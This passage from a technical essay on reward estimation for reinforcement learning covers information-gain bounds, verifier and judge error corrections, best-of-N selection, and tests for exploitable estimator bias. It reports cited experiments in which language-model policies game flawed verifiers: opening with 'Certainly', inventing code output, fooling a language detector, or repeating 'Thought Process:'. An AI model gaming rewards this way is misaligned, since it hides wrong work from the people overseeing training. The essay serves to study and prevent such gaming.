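Re-optimising after each rating ranks first by the upper bound, and random designs rank above DAD. The lower bound reverses both results. The reinforcement-learning policy is very likely better than DAD, since its lower bound is above DAD's upper bound. Its range overlaps with that of re-optimisation, so the bounds don't show which of those two is better. Blau and colleagues did not train on the upper bound, so the table shows how selection by that bound could go wrong, not what a policy trained on it would learn.

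When the likelihood is known, the contrastive bound is a sensible default, with enough draws to put log K a nat or two above the gain that designers expect. This becomes impractical for large gains, since a ceiling of 20 nats would require nearly half a billion draws per history.

### When a second network learns alongside the policy

A learned estimate of the posterior can replace most or all of those draws. Foster and colleagues describe a version of the contrastive bound that draws from a trained proposal q instead of the prior p. This raises the ceiling by log(q(θ₀)/p(θ₀)), where θ₀ is the true value. *Cross-Entropy Estimators for Sequential Experiment Design with Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, 2023) drops the contrastive draws altogether and reports better policies and more accurate estimates of large gains. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*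 (2023) also trains a posterior network with the policy. Two later systems cited in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), *ALINE* and *JADAI*, learn design and inference jointly.

If the simulator can produce outcomes but not their likelihoods, the second network can be a critic. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) trains one critic alongside the policy, using either the InfoNCE or the NWJ bound. The bound is tight only when the critic is optimal.

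All these methods train the policy and the second network to raise the same lower bound, which is safer than the funnel experiment of Luo and colleagues, where training rewarded a loose bound. But the policy may settle on designs whose results the network can already use. Suppose a posterior network has learned to use readings from detector B but still returns the prior for every reading from A. The Barber–Agakov bound is then 4.61 nats for B and zero for A, so the policy chooses B. As a result, the network trains on fewer readings from A and may never learn to use them.

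I expect this early in training, when the network is weakest, although the published gains suggest it doesn't prevent good results. Training the network on some randomly chosen designs should reduce the risk. Before comparing two finished policies, designers should also fit a new network to each one and score it on fresh simulations, because a network trained on a fixed set of outcomes can memorise them, as MINE's critic did above.

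### Questions from language models

A yes-or-no answer carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the ceiling matters little when a language model asks such questions one at a time. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, select questions without any training. The model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far and proposes candidate questions. The code then picks the question with the highest value of

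(entropy of the average answer) − (average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis).

This is a contrastive estimate in which each sampled hypothesis takes a turn as the true one.

They tested it on the game of Twenty Questions with six language models and three kinds of target. Success rates were on average 37.4 percentage points higher than with simply prompting the model for a good question. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the success rate rose from 45 to 86 per cent.

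One of their variants tests a biased estimator. It drops the second term, which amounts to assuming that anyone who knows the truth would answer with certainty. This makes every question look more informative than it is, especially vague ones. In their example, the answer to whether someone prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain once the person's identity is known. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and target, the success rate was 71 per cent with the full formula, 58 per cent without the second term and 30 per cent with prompting. When the task was to learn a user's taste in films, the variant did no better than prompting.

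Another variant kept the full formula but did not remove hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers from the model's beliefs. It averaged 27 per cent, slightly worse than prompting. A good estimator of information gain helps little if the beliefs behind it are wrong. Choudhury and colleagues also warn that questions written to split the sampled hypotheses evenly can overfit that sample, and they found this approach less effective for film tastes.

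Training a model on such a score gives it more ways to exploit errors. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) rewards an agent for reducing the entropy of its own beliefs about what the user wants. If the agent can influence how those beliefs change, it could earn this reward by becoming overconfident. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen model assigns to the correct answer. Training can't change the frozen model, and unfounded confidence in a wrong answer earns no reward.

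A reward that compares two models also depends on the weaker one. *RLP* (2025) trains a model to reason before it predicts the next token. The reward is the token's log-probability after the reasoning minus its log-probability under a baseline model that doesn't reason. A poor baseline raises the reward equally for every chain of thought at the same point in the text, so it doesn't favour one chain over another.

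That protection disappears when the policy chooses the text. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) trains a model to write questions. It fits a small model to the previous round, then scores each new question by how much harder it is for the small model to predict than that round's average. This score alone would reward random words, so the more general reward it is combined with has to rule them out.

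## Correct for errors in verifiers and learned judges

Rewards for language models are often simpler than information gain. A verifier returns 1 if it classifies an answer as correct and 0 otherwise. It may be a program that compares the answer with an answer key, a set of software tests, or another language model acting as a judge. Its output is only an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

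Verifiers differ in the kinds of errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge on the same test rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

### Undoing constant error rates

Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a right one. The verdict v then averages a on wrong answers and 1 − b on right ones. To make these averages 0 and 1, subtract a and divide by the difference:

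corrected reward = (v − a)/(1 − a − b).

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a = 0.1 and rejects right ones at rate b = 0.2. Subtracting a from the verdict (1 or 0) and dividing by 1 − a − b = 0.7 gives accepted answers a reward of 1.286 and rejected answers −0.143. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Dividing by 0.7 also roughly doubles the variance, from 0.16 to 0.33 for right answers and from 0.09 to 0.18 for wrong ones.

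Under plain averaging, the correction changes only the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Subtracting the constant a shifts the baseline and dividing by 0.7 changes the scale, so the reward's gradient keeps its direction. Suppose the reference policy is right 20 per cent of the time and β is 0.25. The best policy is right 93 per cent of the time with exact rewards, but only 80 per cent with raw verdicts. Correcting the verdicts restores 93 per cent, and so does keeping the raw verdicts and cutting β to 0.175.

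GRPO cancels the correction, because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes any change of scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had and divides by that. This matters most for very hard and very easy questions. With the same error rates, using raw verdicts shrinks the average update to 70 per cent of its proper size when the policy answers a question correctly half the time, and to 45 per cent when it answers correctly one time in twenty.

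The correction was tested by flipping exact rewards at known rates. The table gives accuracy for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Policy and test | Exact rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 |
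| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |

The correction helped in every row, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain. On GSM8K, Llama scored 5 points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with exact rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, though luck could also explain the result. In another experiment they corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual normalisation, which should be equivalent to no correction. Accuracy with one reward model was 72.8 per cent, against 76.5 without the correction. If equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points between runs, the full method's 79.1 per cent is weak evidence that the correction helps.

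In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections. The backward correction is the formula above. The forward correction needs only b and is meant to give the average update the right direction, but not the right scale. One such reward is b for an accepted answer and b − 1 for a rejected one. With b = 0.2, right answers then average 0 and wrong ones average −0.7. A small language model estimates b during training by rechecking some of the answers the rule-based checker rejected.

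In their experiments, both corrections beat uncorrected training, and the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which fits the algebra above.

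Letting the second model overturn rejections is riskier than using it to estimate b. Suppose the judge with the MATH-500 error rates above rechecks everything the rule-based checker rejects. If their errors are independent, the share of right answers rejected falls from 10.4 to 1.7 per cent, but the share of wrong answers accepted rises from zero to 33.6 per cent, so 1 − a − b falls from 0.90 to 0.65. TinyV, which uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

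### How much random noise training tolerates

The quantity J = 1 − a − b also determines whether training works. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with GRPO and shows that wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, accuracy also changed direction at J = 0.

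For the same J, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 per cent with mostly false rejections and 14.6 per cent with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 per cent with exact rewards. GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the difference. It makes the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers equal to J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. If the policy is right 20 per cent of the time, this gap is 0.82 with a false acceptance rate of a = 0.1 and a false rejection rate of b = 0.6, but 0.63 with the two rates swapped.

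Some policies learn well from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 to 72.0 per cent with 40 per cent of rewards flipped, and to 75.9 per cent without noise. Training failed at 50 per cent noise, where J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30 per cent. MATH-500 can also be a misleading test for Qwen models. Even random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, and that model can complete many of the test's problems from memory.

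The effect of flipped rewards depends on their pattern as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. When they flipped the rewards of all answers to a problem together, late-training reward stayed within 1 point of the noise-free run at flip rates up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. When they flipped 10 per cent of answers or test results individually, the best reward fell by about 4 points. Most of these comparisons use few runs, and all use the same 90 validation problems.

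Flipping rewards individually does more damage than flipping a whole group together. When all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so GRPO makes no update. If the code instead flips each reward independently with probability 0.1, the rewards differ in 57 per cent of such groups, and the resulting updates are entirely noise. These updates average to zero, but they become a larger part of training as the policy improves.

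Rad and colleagues predict that noise with positive J only slows learning and doesn't lower final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and found that the accuracy gap caused by noise persisted even with far more answers per question. A KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their prediction, would be enough to cause a lasting gap, as in the example with β = 0.25. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the penalty has this effect.

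### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

All these corrections assume that a and b are the same for every answer. Suppose the verifier accepts some style of wrong answer half the time, perhaps one with a confident opening and neat headings. With the correction for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this style earns

(0.5 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.571

on average, although every such answer is wrong. An honest attempt earns the policy's chance of being right. On any question that the policy gets right less than 57 per cent of the time, the style therefore pays better than trying to answer. The raw verdicts rank the two options in the same order, so the correction neither causes this problem nor fixes it.

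A low average error rate gives little protection against reward exploitation. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model to recognise valid Sudoku grids. In 0.05 per cent of its training examples, an invalid grid ending in 7 had the label "valid". The model was 99.3 per cent accurate on test data, but after reinforcement learning about 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 per cent were valid.

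Egashira and colleagues studied verifier errors in arithmetic problems, where they could compute the true reward. They made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With exact rewards, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, because the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and invent the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

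The outcome depended largely on how often the policy used a trigger before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers in worse answers caused collapse, while rare ones faded away. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accuracy leveled off when the verifier accepted any answer close to the correct number. The result was worse when it accepted close answers on only one side of that number, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

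Gupta and Joshi report that a policy did not exploit one trigger that worked only half the time, so a policy may not always exploit the half-accepted style. Real judges can have much stronger triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94 per cent of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. They found no test of either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against errors of this kind.

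False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances because the policy can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both learned more slowly but kept improving. But if the verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy can't learn to answer those questions.

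A wrong answer key is another error that depends on the question. The checker rejects every right answer and always accepts one wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a model's apparent mistakes as keys, after removing the 16 per cent that turned out to be correct. Training only on wrong keys lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points. With half the keys wrong, Cai and colleagues' forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. A correction that treats all questions alike can't reverse the reward on the questions with wrong keys.

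Repairing the answer keys did help. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions that ask a model to write database queries and found errors in 372. Training on the corrected versions improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

Occasional exact rewards can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier on every tenth step, runs that had levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and the policy usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

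### What repeated judging and ensembles repair

Averaging verdicts from several runs of the same judge reduces the error that varies between runs. It doesn't change the average verdict, so the half-accepted style still earns 0.571. Other ways of combining the verdicts do change it. The table recalculates the correction for each rule, assuming that three runs of the judge err independently.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Ordinary wrong answers accepted | Corrected reward of the half-accepted style |
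|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 80% | 10% | 0.571 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 0.544 |
| All three must accept | 51.2% | 0.1% | 0.243 |

Requiring all three runs to accept works well here, but it backfires if the judge's errors on this style are fixed, so that it always accepts half of these wrong answers and always rejects the other half. Three runs then accept 50 per cent of them, almost the same share as of right answers, and the corrected reward rises to 0.98. Before choosing a rule, designers should rerun the judge on wrong answers that it accepted and see how often the verdict changes.

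Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If m judges have equally noisy errors and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about two effective votes. By this formula, that means a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more such judges could never raise the number above 2.3. In that study, cleverer ways to combine the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to nine independent judges.

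Uncertainty penalties lower the reward where the reward model's estimate is uncertain. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, PURM, that gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single number. An answer's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other answers. The policy receives the answer's mean reward minus λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

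The PURM paper trained a three-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and tracked its score on a separate model that stood in for the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, that score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. A model with several output heads that takes account of their lowest score did no better, and an ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly. PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. The separate model was trained on the other half of the same preference data, so this test could miss any bias that the two halves share.

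Such a penalty misses consistent labeling errors, because the uncertainty it relies on reflects inconsistent data. In another of their experiments, they reversed a growing share of the preference labels in PURM's training data. Its uncertainty rose until about half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences.

Measuring uncertainty by overlap may create another loophole. If two answers' rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 10 apart, their overlap is about 0.000004. An answer that scores far above all others would then receive almost no penalty, unless its own standard deviation were large. Sun and colleagues compare each answer with up to 10,000 recent ones, so the penalty could return once many answers score that high.

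### Picking the best of N answers

Selection with a learned score can go wrong even when no model is trained on that score. The standard early study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). As Timor and colleagues summarise it, the gap between the learned reward and the reward it stands for grows with the amount of optimisation. In best-of-N selection, more optimisation means more candidates.

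With a yes-or-no verifier, the benefit of more candidates has a ceiling. If a share p of answers is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p(1 − b)/(p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

For p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the ceiling is 77 per cent. For a harder question with p = 0.05, it is only 30 per cent. Once the verifier has accepted at least one candidate, further candidates don't help.

When a judge gives graded scores, designers can select the highest-scoring answer, but they risk selecting a wrong answer that the judge overrates. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but scores higher than every other kind of answer, and the rest follow the same rates as before. The table shows the chance that the selected answer is right.

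| Candidates | Without the top-scoring error | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 8 | 74% | 68% |
| 16 | 77% | 66% |
| 64 | 77% | 41% |
| 256 | 77% | 6% |

The best choice here is nine or ten candidates. If the top-scoring error occurred once in 10,000 answers, 256 candidates would still be safe, but a test on a few hundred labelled answers would probably not reveal the error. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result that the verifier's ability to separate right from wrong answers at its strictest threshold limits the accuracy that selection can reach, and that experiments with few candidates can't predict this limit. Designers should therefore choose N by checking the winners at the largest N they plan to use, not by extrapolating from small N.

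Pessimistic selection ranks answers by score minus a multiple of the score's uncertainty. In the earlier example of outputs A and B, the highest of ten noisy scores for the worthless B beat A 82 per cent of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations from each score lowers B's win rate to 1.3 per cent. With 1,000 copies of B, B still wins 74 per cent of the time, so the penalty has to grow with the number of candidates. Subtracting √(2 log N) standard deviations, or 3.7 for 1,000 candidates, lowers the rate to about 0.1 per cent.

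This caution also leads to rejecting good answers with uncertain scores, and it doesn't protect against confident errors by the judge, such as the one in the table. It suits noisy scores whose spread designers can measure by rerunning the judge.

Selecting during generation is more fragile than selecting among finished answers. Some methods use a process verifier, which scores partial answers, to steer the model as it writes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* observes that seemingly harmless errors in the verifier can build up until standard methods fail. If the verifier makes one kind of continuation 2 per cent too likely at each of 200 steps, the finished text is about 52 times too likely to be of that kind.

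## Test the estimator before and during training

The policy will probably learn to exploit an estimator's weak points if designers don't find them first. Tests with known answers need the least compute and should come first. Tests on the policy's own outputs need more compute, but only they can show which errors the policy has learned to exploit.

### Compare estimates with exact values

An evidence estimator returns a single number, and a wrong number looks much like a right one. Grosse and colleagues therefore tested their code in four steps:

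1. They checked the code's conditional probabilities against the joint probability. The ratio p(x | u)/p(x′ | u) must equal p(x, u)/p(x′, u) exactly, so this needs no simulation.
2. They ran the Geweke test, which generates parameters and data together in two ways. One simulates both from the model, and the other alternates between moving the parameters with the sampler and redrawing the data. If the sampler is correct, the two distributions match.
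3. They compared estimates with exact evidence on problems small enough to solve.
4. They checked that different estimators agreed on easy problems.

The probability checks caught the vast majority of bugs. The Geweke test and the exact comparisons caught a few, and checking whether estimators agreed with each other caught none.

If an estimator should be unbiased for Z, designers should average Ẑ/Z over many runs and check that the result is 1. Averaging log Ẑ instead would make a correct estimator look faulty, because the average of log Ẑ lies below log Z. With twelve draws from the prior on the three-toss problem, 10,000 runs measure the average ratio to within about 0.002, enough to detect a 1 per cent bias.

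Some large problems also have exact answers. A formula gives the exact evidence for the earlier twenty-coin program, which prior averaging was far from able to estimate. But models like this one have a single smooth peak, so they can't show how an estimator performs on models with several peaks.

### Trap the evidence between two bounds

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, the method of forward and backward runs described earlier, extends the comparison to simulated data from models with no exact answer:

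1. Draw u from the program's prior, simulate a data set from it, and keep u as the exact posterior draw.
2. Run annealed importance sampling forwards, from the prior to the posterior. Each step raises β and adds the increase in β times log L(u), with u drawn at the lower β.
3. Run the same steps backwards from the saved u. Each step adds the same product, but with u drawn at the higher β.
4. Add intermediate steps until the two totals agree to within about a nat.
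5. Run the training estimator on the same simulated data and compare.

Draws from distributions nearer the posterior have higher likelihoods on average, so the forward total tends to be too low and the backward total too high. For the three tosses, going straight from prior to posterior gives an average of −3, and going straight back gives −2.25. The true value is −2.485. With perfect moves, adding one intermediate distribution at β = 1/2 changes the averages to −2.71 and −2.34, and using ten equal steps reduces the gap between them to 0.075 nats.

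Grosse and colleagues used the method to test estimators on three models: one that groups data into clusters, one that approximates a table of numbers with a few factors (low rank), and one that gives each data point a set of yes-or-no attributes. Each simulated data set had 50 points in 25 dimensions. The longest forward and backward runs agreed to within 1 nat, and the researchers used their average as the true value. The table gives typical errors and run times for the three estimators that came within 10 nats of the true value on at least one model.

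| Estimator | Clusters | Low rank | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed importance sampling | 7.0 nats, 38 seconds | 8.6 nats, 1.6 seconds | 7.5 nats, 16.5 minutes |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, one particle | 4.6 nats, 10 seconds | Over 10 nats | 4.7 nats, 69 minutes |
| Nested sampling | 5.7 nats, 51 seconds | Over 10 nats | 9.0 nats, 15 minutes |

Errors of this size can exceed the differences between models. When Grosse and colleagues fitted all three models to each data set, the correct model led the others by 5.7 to 69.1 nats. On the cluster data, an optimised ELBO stayed 15 nats too low, more than the smallest of those leads. A variant of Chib's method was over 1,000 nats too low on the low-rank data. Combining 25 runs hardly improved the inaccurate estimators, so a few long runs were usually a better use of compute than many short ones.

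The simulated data may look nothing like the real data. Grosse and colleagues fixed quantities such as noise levels, because data simulated from vague priors usually had structure that was either undetectable or obvious. A policy that writes vague priors would cause the same problem. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposes a different test on simulated data, but its caution about interpreting the results also applies here. A method that fails on simulated data will do badly on that model, but one that passes may still fail on real data.

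### Check the largest importance weights

The Pareto diagnostic works on the real data. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate how heavy the tail of the weights is and whether the number of draws is large enough for it. With S draws, the code

1. computes all S importance weights,
2. takes the largest ones, either a fifth of them or 3√S, whichever is fewer (67 for 500 draws),
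3. fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the next largest weight, and
4. reports the fitted shape, k̂.

If the shape k is positive, the probability of a weight above x falls like x^(−1/k). The weights from the narrower proposal for the three tosses have a 1/x² tail, so k = 0.5. Unlike the Hill estimator, the fit can also return a negative k, which suggests that the weights have an upper limit.

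| k̂ | What it suggests | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Finite variance | Up to 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but a smoothed average is still usable | 100 to about 2,200 |
| 0.7 to 1 | Bias dominates, and error bars become unreliable | 100,000 at 0.8, ten billion at 0.9 |
| 1 or more | The draws behave as if the mean were infinite | No number is enough |

The last column gives the minimum number of draws by the rule of thumb 10^(1/(1−k̂)). Solving for k̂ gives the highest acceptable value for S draws, 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.63 for 500. Above about 2,000 draws, Vehtari and colleagues keep the limit at 0.7.

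These limits apply when the code smooths the average by replacing the largest weights with typical values from the fitted distribution. Smoothing reduces the error but adds a little bias, so the log N limit on overshoot no longer strictly holds. If the reward uses raw weights, 0.5 is the more relevant warning level.

Ordinary error bars can look normal when the variance is infinite. Stan's software guide *pareto diagnostics* shows this with 4,000 draws from Student's t-distribution. With 1.5 degrees of freedom, the variance is infinite, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.13, while k̂ is 0.69. With one degree of freedom, the mean doesn't exist, but the formula still gives a standard error of 1.5, while k̂ is 1.0.

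Finite variance does not guarantee a reliable estimate either. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a proposal with heavier tails than its normal target, so the weights had an upper limit and therefore finite variance. In 128 dimensions, only a few draws had a weight noticeably above zero. The diagnostic detected this because it is computed from the sampled weights, and the largest of these were far below the limit.

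They also used k̂ to decide which models to refit. They had 283 tumour samples and wanted to know how well models of 105 proteins predicted each sample from the others. Refitting every model without each sample would have taken 125 days. Reweighting the existing posterior draws took less than a minute, and k̂ exceeded 0.7 in 352 cases with normal errors and 53 with Student's t errors. Refitting only those took 42 hours. The error estimates were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 but failed when it was above.

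The diagnostic can't detect problems in regions that no draw has reached. In the earlier program with half its posterior on one of 100,000 values, most runs find only equal weights, so the diagnostic shows no sign of a heavy tail. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist but say they have never met one in their simulations and applications, except with very few draws. However, no policy had written the models they tested to earn a high score.

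Bidirectional Monte Carlo can expose this program if every data set has its own hidden value. Half of the simulated draws then land on that value, and a single backward step from there gives an estimate 10.8 nats above the true log evidence. But if only the real data have a hidden value, simulated data will almost never reveal it.

A program can be good even if its k̂ is high. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that k̂ tends to rise with the number of dimensions, and that an approximation with a large value can still be useful. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) uses k̂ only to decide whether to trust the importance sampling, not to judge the approximation itself. Designers should therefore respond to a high value with a better estimator rather than subtract k̂ from the reward, which would push the policy towards models with few parameters.

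### Search for the errors that training would find

The tests so far use models that designers chose. A more direct test searches for outputs that maximise

(training estimate) − (a far costlier estimate).

Designers can reuse the training code for this, with the difference as the reward, or they can randomly change programs and keep the changes that widen the difference. With the Laplace approximation, such a search would soon favour programs written in terms of p over equivalent programs written in terms of log-odds.

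The search selects large differences from noisy estimates. If each difference has a random error of 0.5 nats, the largest of 10,000 will average about 1.9 nats even when neither estimator is biased. A difference therefore counts as a finding only if it persists in fresh runs. Finding none is weak evidence that training can't exploit the estimator, because the training run may search for longer.

The higher-compute estimate must itself be accurate enough. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) addresses the same problem for differential equations, using k̂ to check a faster solver against a more accurate one. It then increases the accuracy of the better solver and checks whether k̂ stabilizes. Designers can similarly increase the number of temperatures or draws until the higher-compute estimate stops changing.

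Next, they should plot the error against features that the policy controls, such as the number of parameters, the width of the priors, the parameterisation and the length of the output. In the earlier harmonic mean example, widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 raised the error in the log evidence from 1.1 to 5.7 nats. That is a slope of one against the natural logarithm of the width, so the error grows by one nat each time the width is multiplied by 2.72. A constant error of 5 nats would be much less worrying because it would cancel.

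A separate plot of the spread across repeated estimates is useful because selecting for high estimates favors outputs whose estimates vary more. Neither plot can show a dependence on a feature that nobody measured.

### Rescore the outputs that scored highest

Once training starts, designers can measure overshoot directly. Suppose an output scored 12. The designers run the same estimator on it 25 more times with fresh randomness, and the runs average 7. A far costlier estimator gives 4. The overshoot of 8 then splits into two parts:

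- 12 − 7 = 5 is luck, because fresh draws remove it.
- 7 − 4 = 3 is bias, because it remains however often the same estimator runs.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.5, so both parts are clearly above zero. The more resource-intensive estimate also needs an error bar.

Running the training estimator with more draws shows whether the bias comes from using too few. Suppose the true value is 4, and using four times as many draws lowers the average estimate from 7 to 4.75. The bias has then fallen from 3 to 0.75, as expected if it is inversely proportional to the number of draws. If the average stayed at 7, adding draws would waste compute, and the designers would need a different estimator.

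Picking a new winner from the fresh scores biases the winning score upward again, though by less. For 800 equally good outputs with normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest score averages 3.2 above the truth. If the code rescores the top 20 and reports the highest fresh score, that score still averages 1.9 above the truth. To remove this bias, the designers have to score the final winner once more and report the new score.

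They should also rescore a random sample of outputs to measure how much the policy's ordinary outputs have improved. The top scorers are still needed because they show where the errors are largest, and a random sample alone easily misses rare faults. A sample needs about 600 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including a fault that affects one output in 200. A fault that raises the score moves a program to the top, so Karwowski and colleagues could usefully have added the highest-scoring programs of every batch to their small periodic checks.

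### When two estimators share a bias

The split into 5 and 3 assumes that the more compute-intensive estimate is correct. If the output's true reward is 1, both estimators are at least 3 too high, and rescoring the output any number of times will not reveal the error. Likelihood hacking has this effect on any pair of correct samplers. Grosse and colleagues cite Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can all give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

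The more compute-intensive estimator should therefore fail in a different way. Annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo both start from the prior and both miss hidden peaks, so their agreement is weak evidence that no peak was missed. Agreement between one of them and an estimator that starts from posterior draws is stronger evidence, because the two usually err in opposite directions. It is not proof, since a posterior sampler can miss the same peak.

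A check also becomes less useful once it is part of the reward. One example is scoring two outputs with a reward that subtracts the disagreement between the estimators.

| | Training estimate | Costlier estimate | True reward | Estimate minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output P | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Output Q | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Without the penalty, training would not push the policy towards either P or Q. The penalty pushes it towards Q, the worse output, and the measured disagreement falls to zero as the true reward falls.

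The rules for applying a check can also create incentives. When Karwowski and colleagues used SafeStan during training, any program that their translator could not turn into Stan kept its reward. The translator handled every program that ran in that experiment, but over a longer run the rule would reward a policy for writing hacks in a form the translator can't handle. Withholding the reward from untranslatable programs would remove this incentive, but it would also reject some legitimate programs.

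I would still put a sound check into the reward, because leaving it out would keep rewarding a known fault. But at least one other check should stay out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoints, since even occasional use adds some selection. If designers use a reserved estimator that is unbiased for Z to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, the winner's log score can exceed its true value by an average of up to log 20, or 3.0 nats.

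### Random seeds

A policy can exploit a seed it can predict, so the scoring code should choose the seed after the policy submits the program, from a source the program can't read. The scoring code should also use its own random generator, because a Python program can reset the shared one. Storing the seed afterwards keeps the score reproducible.

Computing the seed from the program's text is a mistake because it gives each version of the text a fixed error, and even changing a comment produces a new error. Training can then favor versions whose error happens to raise their score, and rerunning them won't expose the error because the score will be the same.

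Outputs in the same group can safely share a seed if it is new at every step. Shared draws give the outputs similar errors, which partly cancel when the code compares them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of a difference is a tenth of what it would be with independent draws. The log N limit still applies. Karwowski and colleagues similarly drew new coin-toss data for each prompt at each step and scored all 160 programs for that prompt on the same tosses.

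To test for a seed problem, designers can rescore a random sample of outputs with new seeds. The average score should stay about the same. If it falls, the policy has learned something about the old seeds.

### Sample budgets that depend on the score

Giving high scorers more runs saves compute when the aim is to find the best output. For example, the code could run 800 programs once each, the top 80 ten more times, and the top 8 another hundred times. This takes 2,400 runs, compared with 88,800 if every program gets 111. If the programs are equally good and the final choice uses only the last hundred runs, the winner's score overshoots its true value by an average of 0.14 standard deviations of a single run, compared with 3.2 if the winner is chosen after one run each. The main drawback is that one unlucky run can eliminate an excellent program.

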